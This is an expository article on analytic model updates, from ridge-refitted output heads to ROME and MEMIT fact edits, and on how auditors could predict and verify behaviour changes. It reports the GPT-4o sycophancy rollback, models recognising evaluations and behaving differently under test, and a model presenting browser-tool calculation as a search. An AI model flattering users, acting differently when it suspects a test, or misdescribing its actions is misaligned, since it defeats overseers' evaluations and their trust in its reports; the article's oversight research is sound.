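# Analytic model updates and the auditing of behavior changes

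## What is an analytic update, and what would auditing one mean?

An analytic update is a change to a trained AI model's weights that developers can calculate with a formula, or whose effect on some stated quantity they can calculate or bound with one. Developers make most updates to deployed models by further training instead, which applies many small corrections whose end result nobody can write down beforehand, and they find out what the new model does mainly by trying it. If they used only analytic updates, an overseer (a regulator, an outside auditor, or a safety team inside the company) might be able to predict how behavior will change and then confirm it. Whether this would work depends on how much of a model's behavior with users can be predicted from calculations about its weights.

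### A model, its weights and its scores

A deployed model is a function that takes an input, usually text, and returns scores for the possible outputs. Its weights, billions of numbers in a large language model, determine the function, which stays the same as long as they do. Developers can alter what users see without changing the weights, by rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) or by letting the model look things up. An update in the strict sense replaces the model now in service, the incumbent, with a candidate whose weights differ.

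Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. The numbers that reach the output layer are the features of the input, written h(x), and the output layer is called the head. The head is usually linear, with z = W·h(x) and one row of W for each possible output. Each entry of z is a raw score called a logit. The softmax formula, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), turns logits into probabilities, and the option with the highest score is the model's decision. A classifier stops there, but a language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of one), picks one, appends it to the text and runs again, so a reply of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of passes.

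Ordinary training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The developer chooses a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad by some standard, and computes its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The weights are then moved a small step in the opposite direction: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, η is the step size and L is the loss. This repeats for thousands of steps, each using the next batch of examples. Because each step starts where the last one ended, the result depends on the order of the examples, the step size and even how the hardware rounds numbers.

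A variant that takes fewer resources freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 W₀ holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter holds 65,536, or one for every 256 in W₀. The adapter is therefore easy to store, inspect and remove, but it can still have a strong effect because the rank doesn't limit how large the entries of BA can grow.

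Researchers often use KL divergence to measure how far a candidate has moved from the incumbent. It compares the probabilities p and q that the two models give for the same input: KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero when the two distributions are identical, but it does not count changed decisions. If the incumbent splits 60–40 between two answers and the candidate splits 40–60, the divergence is about 0.08 and the decision changes. A shift from 99–1 to 90–10 gives a similar divergence, about 0.07, without changing the decision.

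### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, finishing the next day. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It rewrote the system prompt late that night and on Monday started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

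OpenAI says it updates ChatGPT's models by fine-tuning them on ideal responses and then using reinforcement learning. In that second stage, the model's responses are scored using a mix of reward signals, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. The April candidate combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

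OpenAI's tests did not catch the sycophancy. Offline evaluations, which score a candidate on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the candidate in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the behavior "felt" slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI gave the favorable test results more weight than the testers' concerns. OpenAI did not announce the update proactively because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It later listed "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch" among the lessons it had learned.

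Two features of the episode bear on analytic updates. The harmful quantity was one that nobody had chosen to measure, which is an argument for bounds on how far a candidate can move in any direction, since such a bound would not require anyone to think of sycophancy beforehand. And changes that passed singly failed in combination. In a linear model the effects of two weight changes on the logits simply add, so an engineer can work out the combination on paper. A deep network offers no such guarantee. (Even in the linear case, two shifts that are each too small to flip a decision may flip it together, so someone still has to do the sum.)

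### What tests of the finished model can miss

OpenAI has since developed a better way to test a model before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take recent conversations with the old model, remove its last reply and have the candidate model write a new one. Language-model graders with fixed instructions then count how often each of 20 kinds of misbehavior occurs. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the production figures they were meant to predict. Across several releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54% for an older test made of prompts that had provoked misbehavior before. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports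 that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

That is real predictive power, and analytic methods have to be judged against it, but the method has limits. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator and presents the action as a search, and they found 35.2. Over all 20 categories, the replays did no better on average than assuming every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates did. The method cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it replays a single reply, not a whole conversation.

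Testing a finished model is also harder if the model can tell a test from real use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, described this problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in 96% of cases considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (also reported in 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Anthropic's own audit examined the model's internals and found signs in 43% of transcripts that it was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness affects behavior.

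Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable production work. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. So awareness of a test doesn't by itself show that the result is wrong, but a tester who doesn't know what the model thinks the test is about can't easily tell which way the result is skewed. Replayed conversations reduce this problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of them as evaluation-like, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and almost 100% of traditional test sets. A calculation from the weights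 avoids the problem entirely, because the weights are the same whether or not the model suspects a test.

All these tests also assume that the model does not change afterwards. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) challenges that assumption. Developers now typically train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it. An evaluation stays valid until the next discrete update because users get the same model that was evaluated. The essay imagines a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users push back when it refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have legitimate reasons. The assistant learns that pushback usually comes from legitimate users, and over thousands of exchanges it refuses less and less. Although nobody attacked the assistant,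 the safety report no longer describes it accurately. Testing it continuously creates another problem, because it also learns from the tests.

The essay, published in January 2026, described continual learning at scale as still fairly far off for frontier models. That judgment may be going out of date. In November 2026, Usama and Qadir wrote in *Where Did the Update Go?* that developers increasingly train deployed language models on the models' own deployment traffic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed remedies including logs of what a model has learned, a separation between stable parts that carry the safety behavior and plastic parts that learn, and "drift bounds", which limit how far a model may move from its evaluated state before someone must evaluate it again. The Initiative conceded that none of these was fully developed. A drift bound needs a quantity to limit and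 a way to calculate it, and analytic updates may provide both.

### Four forms of analytic update

The simplest form refits only the head. Every earlier layer is frozen, so the features of each training example are a fixed list of numbers. Ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) can then find the best W in closed form, meaning by a finite formula with a single answer. The frozen layers and the refitted head are also a clean version of the stable and plastic parts that the Oxford essay calls for.

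A closed-form edit changes one or a few of a network's weight matrices. The method treats a matrix as a kind of lookup table and computes the change that makes a chosen input to that layer produce a chosen new output, while disturbing other outputs as little as possible. Researchers use such edits to alter a single fact that the model states.

Linearized fine-tuning applies to the whole network but replaces it with an approximation. Near the current weights θ₀, the output for an input x is roughly f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·Δθ. This is linear in the weight change Δθ, so fitting it to new data by least squares has a closed-form solution. The approximation is accurate for small weight changes but not for larger ones, and experiments are needed to find where it becomes inaccurate.

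Ordinary gradient training may produce an update with a bounded effect. No formula gives the update's weights, but the developer constrains it, for instance by capping the size of an adapter, so that a formula limits how much some stated quantity can change. An auditor can only confirm that this limit holds, which is a weaker check than recomputing a solution, such as a refitted head, from its inputs and comparing the two matrices.

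### Three audit tasks

"Auditing" an update can mean three different jobs, and a method that does one of them well may be useless for another.

Predicting means saying before release how behavior will change. Developers can do this by replaying conversations and sampling the updated model's responses. With a formula, they could calculate the change instead, possibly before training anything.

Verifying an update means confirming that the deployed update is the one the developer declared. This is easier for closed-form updates, because anyone with the same data and starting weights will compute the same answer up to rounding, whereas repeating a training run can produce different weights. Verification doesn't show whether the update was wise. In April 2025, nobody doubted that ChatGPT was running the weights OpenAI had meant to ship, but OpenAI rolled the update back because it made the model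 too sycophantic.

It remains to check that behavior changed only as declared. This matters more now that regulators in the European Union and the United States have begun to accept changes that a developer specified in advance. Usama and Qadir define the task precisely. Before training, the developer names a declared scope, the set of inputs on which decisions are supposed to change, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it so that nobody can redraw the boundary later. Leakage is the share of inputs outside the scope on which the candidate decides differently from the incumbent. A limit on total change could not replace this measure, because it would also count the changes the update is supposed to make. In one of their examples, 8.9% of traffic fell within the scope and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions there, which amounts to 2.1% of all decisions even with no leakage.

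### The ladder from weights to conduct

In all three tasks, an auditor has to decide what to compare. The auditor can compare an incumbent with a candidate at five ordered levels.

| Rung | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|
| Weights | The matrices themselves, entry by entry |
| One layer's output | The numbers a changed layer produces for a given input |
| Logits | The final scores for a given input |
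| Decisions on real inputs | The top-ranked option, across the traffic the model serves |
| Conduct over long interactions | What the model writes and does over many turns or steps |

An update that is exact at one level may not be exact at the next. If a formula gives the weight change ΔW, then the product the layer computes changes by exactly ΔW·h, where h is the layer's input. This holds for any h, but the auditor can't tell from the formula which inputs real users will produce. The change must then pass through all the remaining layers to reach the logits, and each layer can shrink it, amplify it or change its direction. Only a change to the output head avoids this, because no layers come after it.

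Usama and Qadir prove a theorem that links changes in logits to changes in decisions. If an update moves no option's score by more than δ (leaving aside any shift common to all options), it can change a decision only where the incumbent's top option led the runner-up by 2δ or less, because at worst the top option falls by δ and the runner-up rises by δ. With δ = 0.1 and two options, only decisions with probabilities closer than about 55 to 45 can change. How many real inputs are that close can't be calculated from the update alone, so someone has to measure it on real traffic.

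The top rung is the hardest to reach. Each token a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so one early difference can change the rest of the reply. Usama and Qadir kept a model unchanged but regrouped the requests that the hardware processed together, which alters the rounding. This changed the substance of 11–21% of the model's open-ended chat replies. Because replies varied this much without an update, they could not give a guarantee on chat for any update they tested.

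Sycophancy belongs on this rung. In its first statement on the GPT-4o affair, quoted by the software blogger Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Small shifts also accumulate within a single reply, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. A candidate that stays within 0.001 of the incumbent at every token can drift by 1 over a reply of 1,000 tokens. Under Pinsker's inequality, which uses KL divergence to limit how far probabilities can differ, a divergence of 1 allows the chance of any particular kind of reply to change by as much as 70 percentage points.

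## What can be calculated exactly when only the output layer is refitted?

When the earlier layers are frozen, refitting the output layer means finding the linear function that best fits a table of numbers, which is one of the oldest problems in statistics. *Mathematics of Continual Learning* (Peng and Vidal, 2025) traces the method for solving it one example at a time back to Gauss.

### The ridge solution, all at once and in steps

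Suppose a developer has n training examples with d features each. Stack the features into an n × d matrix Φ with one row per example, and the targets into a matrix Y with one column per class, which holds a 1 where the example belongs to the class and a 0 elsewhere. W also has one column per class here, so an input with features h gets the scores hᵀW. (The raised ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places.) Ridge regression picks the W that minimizes

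‖Y − ΦW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the total squared error on the training data. The second penalizes large weights, and the developer sets its strength by choosing λ, a positive number. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives (ΦᵀΦ + λI)W = ΦᵀY, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

W = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ΦᵀY.

Because λ is positive, the matrix in brackets always has an inverse, even when there are more features than examples, so the problem has exactly one solution.

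The training data enter this formula only through two sums. ΦᵀΦ is the sum over all examples of hhᵀ, a d × d table of products of features, and each column of ΦᵀY is the sum of the features of one class's examples. A developer can therefore keep the two sums, discard the examples, add the contributions of new batches in any order and solve again. The resulting weights are exactly those from fitting all the data at once. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) contains a formal proof of this for the full solution, but not for one compressed to low rank afterwards.

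Inverting a d × d matrix for every batch is slow when d runs into the thousands. The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for the inverse of a matrix after something has been added to it, avoids this. Write R for the inverse (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ on the old data, X for the features of the new batch and V for its targets. Then

R′ = R − RXᵀ(I + XRXᵀ)⁻¹XR

W′ = W + R′Xᵀ(V − XW).

The only new matrix to invert has one row per example in the batch. The second line follows from the joint fit, W′ = R′(ΦᵀY + XᵀV). The old solution satisfies ΦᵀY = R⁻¹W, which equals (R′⁻¹ − XᵀX)W because the new batch adds XᵀX to R⁻¹. Substituting this into the joint fit gives W′ = W + R′Xᵀ(V − XW). Since V − XW is the old head's error on the new batch, data that the head already fits perfectly do not change the weights.

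Analytic continual learning is built on this recursion. It is usually tested on class-incremental learning, in which a classifier learns new categories in batches without access to earlier examples. Ordinary gradient training does badly at this because fitting the newest classes reduces accuracy on the old ones ("catastrophic forgetting"). In *ACIL*, Zhuang, Weng and colleagues (2022) trained an image network by gradient descent on half the classes of a dataset and froze it. They passed its features through a fixed random layer that expanded them to 8,000 or 15,000 numbers, and fitted the head by ridge regression. They then added the remaining classes in 5, 10, 25 or 50 batches, applying the two formulas to each batch and giving W an empty column for each new class. They proved that the result is identical to fitting the head jointly on all the data.

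In practice, accuracy was nearly identical across different numbers of batches. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, average accuracy was 66.30% with 5 batches and 66.01% with 50. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it was 65.34% and 64.35%. PODNet, a competing method that stores some old examples and trains on them again, fell from 64.83% to 57.98% on CIFAR-100 over the same range. Zhuang and colleagues attributed their own small gaps to rounding. The measure may also contribute, because the theorem covers the final weights while the reported accuracy is averaged over all the stages of learning. A run in 50 batches has different stages from a run in 5, so the averages could differ even in perfect arithmetic.

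*GACL* (2024) later extended the proof to batches that mix new classes with familiar ones, which are closer to the data a deployed system receives. *AL-GNN* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proved the same equality for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network.

This equality is guaranteed only while the features stay frozen, because the stored sums describe old examples by their old features and can't be recomputed once those examples are gone. Zhang and colleagues note that the equality no longer follows if the encoder changes. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) describes this as a "recursive dilemma", since freezing the feature extractor limits what the model can learn, but updating it destroys the history that the recursion needs.

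The solution also depends on the penalty λ. In *RanPAC*, McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023) store the two sums for 10,000 randomly projected features, so ΦᵀΦ alone has 100 million entries, and choose λ again by cross-validation after each batch. The order of the data doesn't affect the sums, but it may affect a λ chosen from the data available at the time. Peng and Vidal explain that engineers in signal processing often use a "forgetting factor" to give past examples less and less weight, which deliberately makes the result depend on order. They also warn that the recursion is prone to numerical errors, which the features of pretrained models can amplify. Two correctly performed calculations can therefore differ in the last digits, so an outsider who checks the solution needs a stated tolerance.

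RanPAC also shows that much of an "analytic" system can lie outside the formula. Before the closed-form stage, McDonnell and colleagues train a small adapter by gradient descent on the first batch and then freeze it. The adapter raised RanPAC's accuracy from 89.0% to 92.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.0% to 77.5% on a dataset of car models. An auditor can recompute everything after the adapter but has to take the adapter as given.

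### A head with two features

A small head with two features and a single score shows what the formula does and doesn't determine. The decision is "yes" when the score is positive and "no" when it is negative. The training data are (1,0) with target 1 and (0,1) with target −1, and λ = 1. Then ΦᵀΦ is the identity, the matrix to invert, ΦᵀΦ + λI, is twice the identity, ΦᵀY = (1, −1), and W = (0.5, −0.5). The current head therefore outputs "yes" whenever the first feature is larger than the second.

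Now add a third example, (1,1), with target 1. The matrix to invert becomes

| | |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |

and ΦᵀY becomes (2, 0), which gives W = (0.75, −0.25). The recursion gets there more directly. The incumbent scores (1,1) at 0, so its error is 1, and the formula adds 0.25 to each weight. Order makes no difference. A developer who starts with (1,1), then adds (1,0) and then (0,1), passes through (0.33, 0.33) and (0.6, 0.2) and also arrives at (0.75, −0.25).

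Both weights rose by a quarter, so every input's score moves by a quarter of the sum of its features. For an input with positive features, the incumbent says yes when h₂ < h₁ and the candidate says yes when h₂ < 3h₁. The decision flips exactly where the second feature lies between one and three times the first, and always from no to yes. In a real head with thousands of features and many classes, the boundary between any two classes is a flat surface through the origin. An update tilts it, and inputs in the wedge between the old surface and the new one change sides. (A third class may still outscore both.)

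This calculation does not show which texts or photographs fall in the wedge where the second feature is between one and three times the first. The frozen network computes features from inputs, but there is no formula for deriving a description of the inputs from the wedge. The number of inputs in the wedge can't be determined from the weights either, because it depends on how the features of real inputs are distributed. This update flips a third of all decisions if those features are spread evenly over the square from 0 to 1, but none if the first feature is always the larger one.

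An auditor with a log of real inputs can count exactly how many decisions on that log an update changes. The frozen layers produce the same features for each input before and after the update, so she can run the log through them once, store the features, and evaluate each candidate head with one matrix multiplication. She doesn't need Usama and Qadir's bound on how close a decision must be before it can flip, because she can compare the old and new margins for each input. The effect on future traffic remains uncertain, and someone still has to examine the flipped inputs to find what they have in common.

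### What one training example did

The same algebra isolates the effect of a single example. When the batch has one member, with features x and target y, the inverse in the Woodbury formula shrinks to a division, and the score of any input h changes by

Δz(h) = hᵀRx · (y − xᵀW) / (1 + xᵀRx).

The term hᵀRx measures how much h resembles x, giving less weight to directions where training data are already plentiful. It multiplies the incumbent head's error on the new example. An example therefore changes a score a lot when the head's error on it is large and it resembles the input along directions where training data are scarce.

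Leaving out an example works the same way in reverse. Let W and R now come from all the data, let e = y − xᵀW be the error that the finished head makes on the example, and let g = xᵀRx, a number between 0 and 1 called its leverage. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) derives the exact weights that a fit without the example would have given:

W₋ = W − Rx · e / (1 − g).

A head fitted without the example would have made an error of e / (1 − g) on it. This formula saves a lot of computation because, as *RandALO* (2024) points out, the naive way to leave out each of n examples in turn takes about as much computation as training the model n times. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) explains that the formula needs adjusting if the head has an unpenalized intercept. The formula also holds λ fixed, so it misses part of the example's influence if the developer used the example to choose λ.

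In the two-feature head, leaving out (1,1) returns the weights to (0.5, −0.5), as it should. Leaving out (1,0) gives (0.6, −0.2), which is the full solution multiplied by 0.8, so every score shrinks by a fifth and no decision changes. Leaving out (0,1) gives (0.6, 0.2), so the head outputs yes for every input with positive features. Each case removes one example, so an auditor who only counted changed examples would treat all three alike.

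A developer who must remove someone's data can delete an example exactly by subtracting its contribution from the two sums and solving again, or by applying the leave-one-out formula. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defines successful deletion by comparing it with retraining. For every set of possible models, the probability that the deletion procedure produces a model in that set must be within a factor of e^ε of the probability that retraining without the example would. At ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal, so the results are indistinguishable. The paper's procedure takes one Newton step, which fits a quadratic to the loss at the current weights and moves to its minimum. Because squared error is already quadratic, the step gives exactly the retrained solution, and ε is 0.

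That guarantee covers only the head. ACIL also trained the image network on the first half of the classes, and RanPAC trained the adapter on the first batch. If someone asks for a photograph from those data to be deleted, the formula removes its effect on the head but not on the earlier layers. Exact sums also leak information. Zhuang and colleagues argue that nobody can reconstruct old examples from R alone, but an observer who has R from before and after a one-example update can invert both, subtract, and recover that example's features up to sign.

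### Heads trained with logistic loss

Most classifiers and language models use logistic loss instead of squared error to train the output layer. Logistic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. An example has little effect on the weights if the model already gets it right with confidence, so each example's effect depends on the current weights. Two fixed sums therefore can't replace the data, as they can with squared error, and no finite formula gives the best weights.

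The head is still linear, so anyone who has the old and new weights can calculate the change in every logit and the exact region of feature space where decisions flip, however the developer found those weights. With a penalty on large weights, there is still a single best solution, so a developer who trains to convergence on all the data will reach it regardless of the order of the examples. But she has to keep the old examples, because updating in steps without them no longer gives the same result as fitting all the data jointly.

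Leave-one-out influence becomes an approximation. *RandALO* traces the logistic version to Pregibon in 1981 and credits Rahnama Rad and Maleki with proving, in 2020, that the approximation gives a consistent estimate of expected error on new data when there are many features. An overseer can also use it to estimate how one particular example affected one decision, but without that guarantee.

Deletion becomes approximate as well, and Guo and colleagues bound what is left over. After one Newton step on a logistic head, the gradient that should be zero has a length of at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of examples, each scaled to a length of at most 1, and λ is the penalty per example. Halving the penalty quadruples the bound, and in the worst case the leftover grows in proportion to the number of deletions. (They also give a version of the bound, computed from the actual data, that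 is much tighter in practice.)

Even a small leftover can reveal a deleted example. Guo and colleagues imagine a linear model in which each training example has its own feature. If deletion leaves a tiny weight on that feature where retraining would leave zero, that weight shows the example was in the training data. They therefore add enough random noise to the loss during training to hide the leftover, which gives a certificate with ε above zero.

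In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) found that when the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples, one Newton step is unreliable even for deleting one example, but two steps are enough for a fixed number of deletions. The wide random layers used in analytic learning create similar conditions. RanPAC uses 10,000 features, and CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, or five per feature. A ridge head of that size allows exact deletion in one step, while a logistic head on the same features would need the second step and the noise. This comparison doesn't account for any accuracy lost by using ridge regression instead of fine-tuning.

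### Why old classes move anyway

Zhuang and colleagues call their result "absolute memorization", but in their experiments accuracy on the original classes still fell by 9 to 10 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and about 3 points on ImageNet after all the new classes had been added. This was the least forgetting of any method they compared. Learning without Forgetting, a gradient method that also keeps no old examples, lost more than 40 points on both datasets. They attribute the remaining loss to the larger number of classes, since a network that must distinguish 100 classes will do worse on the first 50 than one trained only on those 50, even if both train on all their data at once. The theorem shows that learning in steps gives the same result as learning jointly, but it doesn't establish how much the joint solution changes as data are added.

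The same proof of equivalence covers all six graph datasets in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but the amount of forgetting varied widely. Average forgetting was 1.4 points on Reddit posts, 4.6 and 9.8 on two citation networks, and 20.5 on a third. A network that simply kept training on each new batch lost between 86 and 100 points. Low forgetting can also mean that the network had learned little in the first place. On another citation network, the loss was 6.4 points, but final accuracy was only 28%.

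One reason for the movement is that ridge regression compromises between conflicting data. Peng and Vidal give a one-feature example in which an input of 2 should produce 4 in the first task, and an input of 1 should produce 1 in the second. The best weight is 2 for the first task and 1 for the second. With equal weight on both examples and no penalty, the joint solution is 1.8, which fits neither example.

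*SPARCL* (Hartley, Surio and colleagues, August 2026) describes a less obvious reason why an old class's weights can change, which applies even when no new example belongs to that class. The weights are the inverse (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹, which all classes share, multiplied by the class's column of ΦᵀY. In that case the column stays fixed, but every new example changes the inverse.

In their toy case, ΦᵀΦ has 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, λ = 1, and one class has the column (2, 0), which gives it weights of (0.4, 0). When new data raise the 4 to 8, the first weight falls to 2/9, about 0.22, a drop of 44%. Suppose the 4 came from four images with features (1, 0), two of which belonged to the class. The class's score for such an image was 2/(4 + 1), roughly its share of the images with those features, reduced a little by the penalty. If four more images with the same features arrive, all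 from a new class, the old class has two of eight and its score drops to 2/(8 + 1). The new class scores 4/9, so these images are now assigned to it. This is correct given the data, but checking whether the old class's training examples had changed would not reveal the change in its behavior.

Hartley and colleagues give the general formula for when new data vary along the same directions as old data. If a direction carries a total s of squared features and new data add δ, the old class's weight along it shrinks by the fraction δ/(s + δ + λ). For a given δ, this fraction is larger when s is small, so the formula alone doesn't support their claim that the damage is worst along the strongest directions, where s is largest. In the toy case, adding 4 along the weak direction would have cut a weight there by two thirds. Strong directions can still matter more for the scores, since typical inputs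 have their largest features along them.

SPARCL freezes the old classes' weights along the strongest feature directions, which together hold about 95% of the total squared features, and refits only the rest. An old class's score can then drift by no more than the length of the weight change times the length of the part of the input's features that lies outside the frozen directions. Hartley and colleagues report that this cut forgetting from 8.8 to 4.5 points, reduced the average drift in old classes' scores from 0.46 to 0.18, and raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 90.05% to 94.52%.

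Those figures may be unreliable. The main results give SPARCL 83.85% on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of objects, but an appendix gives it 58.9% and 56.0% on the same dataset for two orders of the classes. The reproducibility checklist is also headed "for Real Runs". The algebra doesn't depend on the experiments, and anyone can check it by hand.

Freezing part of the old weights also makes the head harder to audit. The result is no longer the joint solution, and it depends on which classes came first, because the early data determine which directions count as strong. A developer can have either a head that anyone can recompute from two sums without knowing its history or one whose old scores stay within a stated bound, but SPARCL does not provide both.

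## Does a closed-form edit inside a network change only what it targets?

Closed-form editing methods change a weight matrix in the middle of a network, usually to make a language model state a different fact. The edit almost never affects only that fact. The methods calculate it with much the same least-squares algebra used to refit a head. The formula gives the exact change in the edited layer's response to any input, but not the change in the model's answers, which also depend on the layers that follow.

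### Feed-forward layers as stores of keys and values

Transformer language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A feed-forward layer has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the token's current representation into a long list of numbers, k. The second, W, turns k into v = Wk, which the network adds to the token's representation. Researchers who edit models call k a key and v a value, and treat W as a store that returns a value for each key.

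This view comes largely from experiments on where models recall facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. They then repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal state at a time from a run without noise. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the effect of feed-forward layers peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The team proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network take in an encoding of a subject and return its properties.

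The proposal works well as a basis for calculating edits, but it may not describe where the network stores facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that this kind of tracing is a very weak predictor of which edits will succeed. A successful edit therefore does not show that the edited layer held the fact, and the old version may survive elsewhere in the network.

### ROME: one fact, one layer

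ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method that Meng and Bau's team built on their tracing results, needs a key k\* for the subject and a value v\* for the new fact. To get the key, the editor runs the model on short texts that end with the subject's name and averages the keys at its last token. The new matrix must return exactly v\* for k\*. Among all the matrices that do, ROME picks the one with the smallest total squared error on the other keys in the store:

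Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

C is the sum of kkᵀ over those other keys, which editors call the key covariance and estimate from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the added matrix by any other key k gives the shift in that key's output:

(v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The fraction measures how much k overlaps with the edited key, k\*. It is 1 when k is k\* and 0 when the two don't overlap. C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that are common in ordinary text.

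A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself. Suppose we want the key (1,0) to return (1,1) instead. ROME adds the missing (0,1) by changing the bottom-left entry of W from 0 to 1. This also changes the output for the key (0.6, 0.8) from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 1.4), a shift of (0, 0.6), because that key's overlap with the edited key is 0.6. The key (0,1) has no overlap with the edited key, so its output doesn't change. The output for (−1,0) shifts by (0,−1), the opposite of the intended change.

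The edit also shifts the layer's output for any other key that overlaps the edited one, in proportion to the overlap. Real keys have thousands of entries, so an overlap of exactly zero would be a coincidence. An auditor with a log of real inputs can compute the direct shift at the edited layer for each input. To find out which decisions change, she then has to run the rest of the network, which she would not need to do with a refitted head.

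### The target value comes from a search

ROME's formula stores whatever vector v\* the editor supplies, but there is no formula for v\* itself. The editor finds v\* by gradient descent with the model's weights fixed, optimizing it so that the model predicts the new answer when v\* replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token. The objective averages over several random opening phrases so that the edit doesn't depend on one context. It also includes a KL penalty on the prompt "[subject] is a", which discourages changes to the model's general representation of the subject.

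An outsider can recompute only part of the edit. If the developer publishes k\*, v\* and C, anyone can check that the weight change follows from them. But repeating the search for v\* may give a different vector, as with any gradient training. Nor can anyone tell from the numbers in v\* whether it encodes only "Paris" or "Paris" and something else. They would have to insert it and see what the model writes.

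### MEMIT: thousands of facts by least squares

ROME edits one fact at a time and fails when it is applied many times. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used ROME to insert 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Only 21.0% of the edits succeeded, and accuracy on unrelated facts dropped from 27.0% to 0.9%.

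Their alternative, MEMIT, solves for a whole batch of facts together. Stack the old keys as the columns of K₀ and their values as M₀, and the new ones as K₁ and M₁. The derivation supposes that the present matrix W already fits the old pairs by least squares. Adding the new pairs then works like adding a batch of data to a refitted head, and the change to W is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = M₁ − WK₁ and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ.

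R is the error of the current matrix on the new facts. The formula no longer contains the old values, which are unknown, so the editor needs only an estimate of C₀. To estimate it, she averages kkᵀ over sampled text and multiplies the result by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly the solution favors old associations over new ones.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) distinguishes the two methods by their constraints. ROME requires the edited key to return the new value, while MEMIT only penalizes missing it. In the two-dimensional example with C₀ = I, MEMIT's formula moves the edited key's output halfway to the new value, to (1, 0.5), and the output for the key (0.6, 0.8) moves by 0.3 instead of 0.6.

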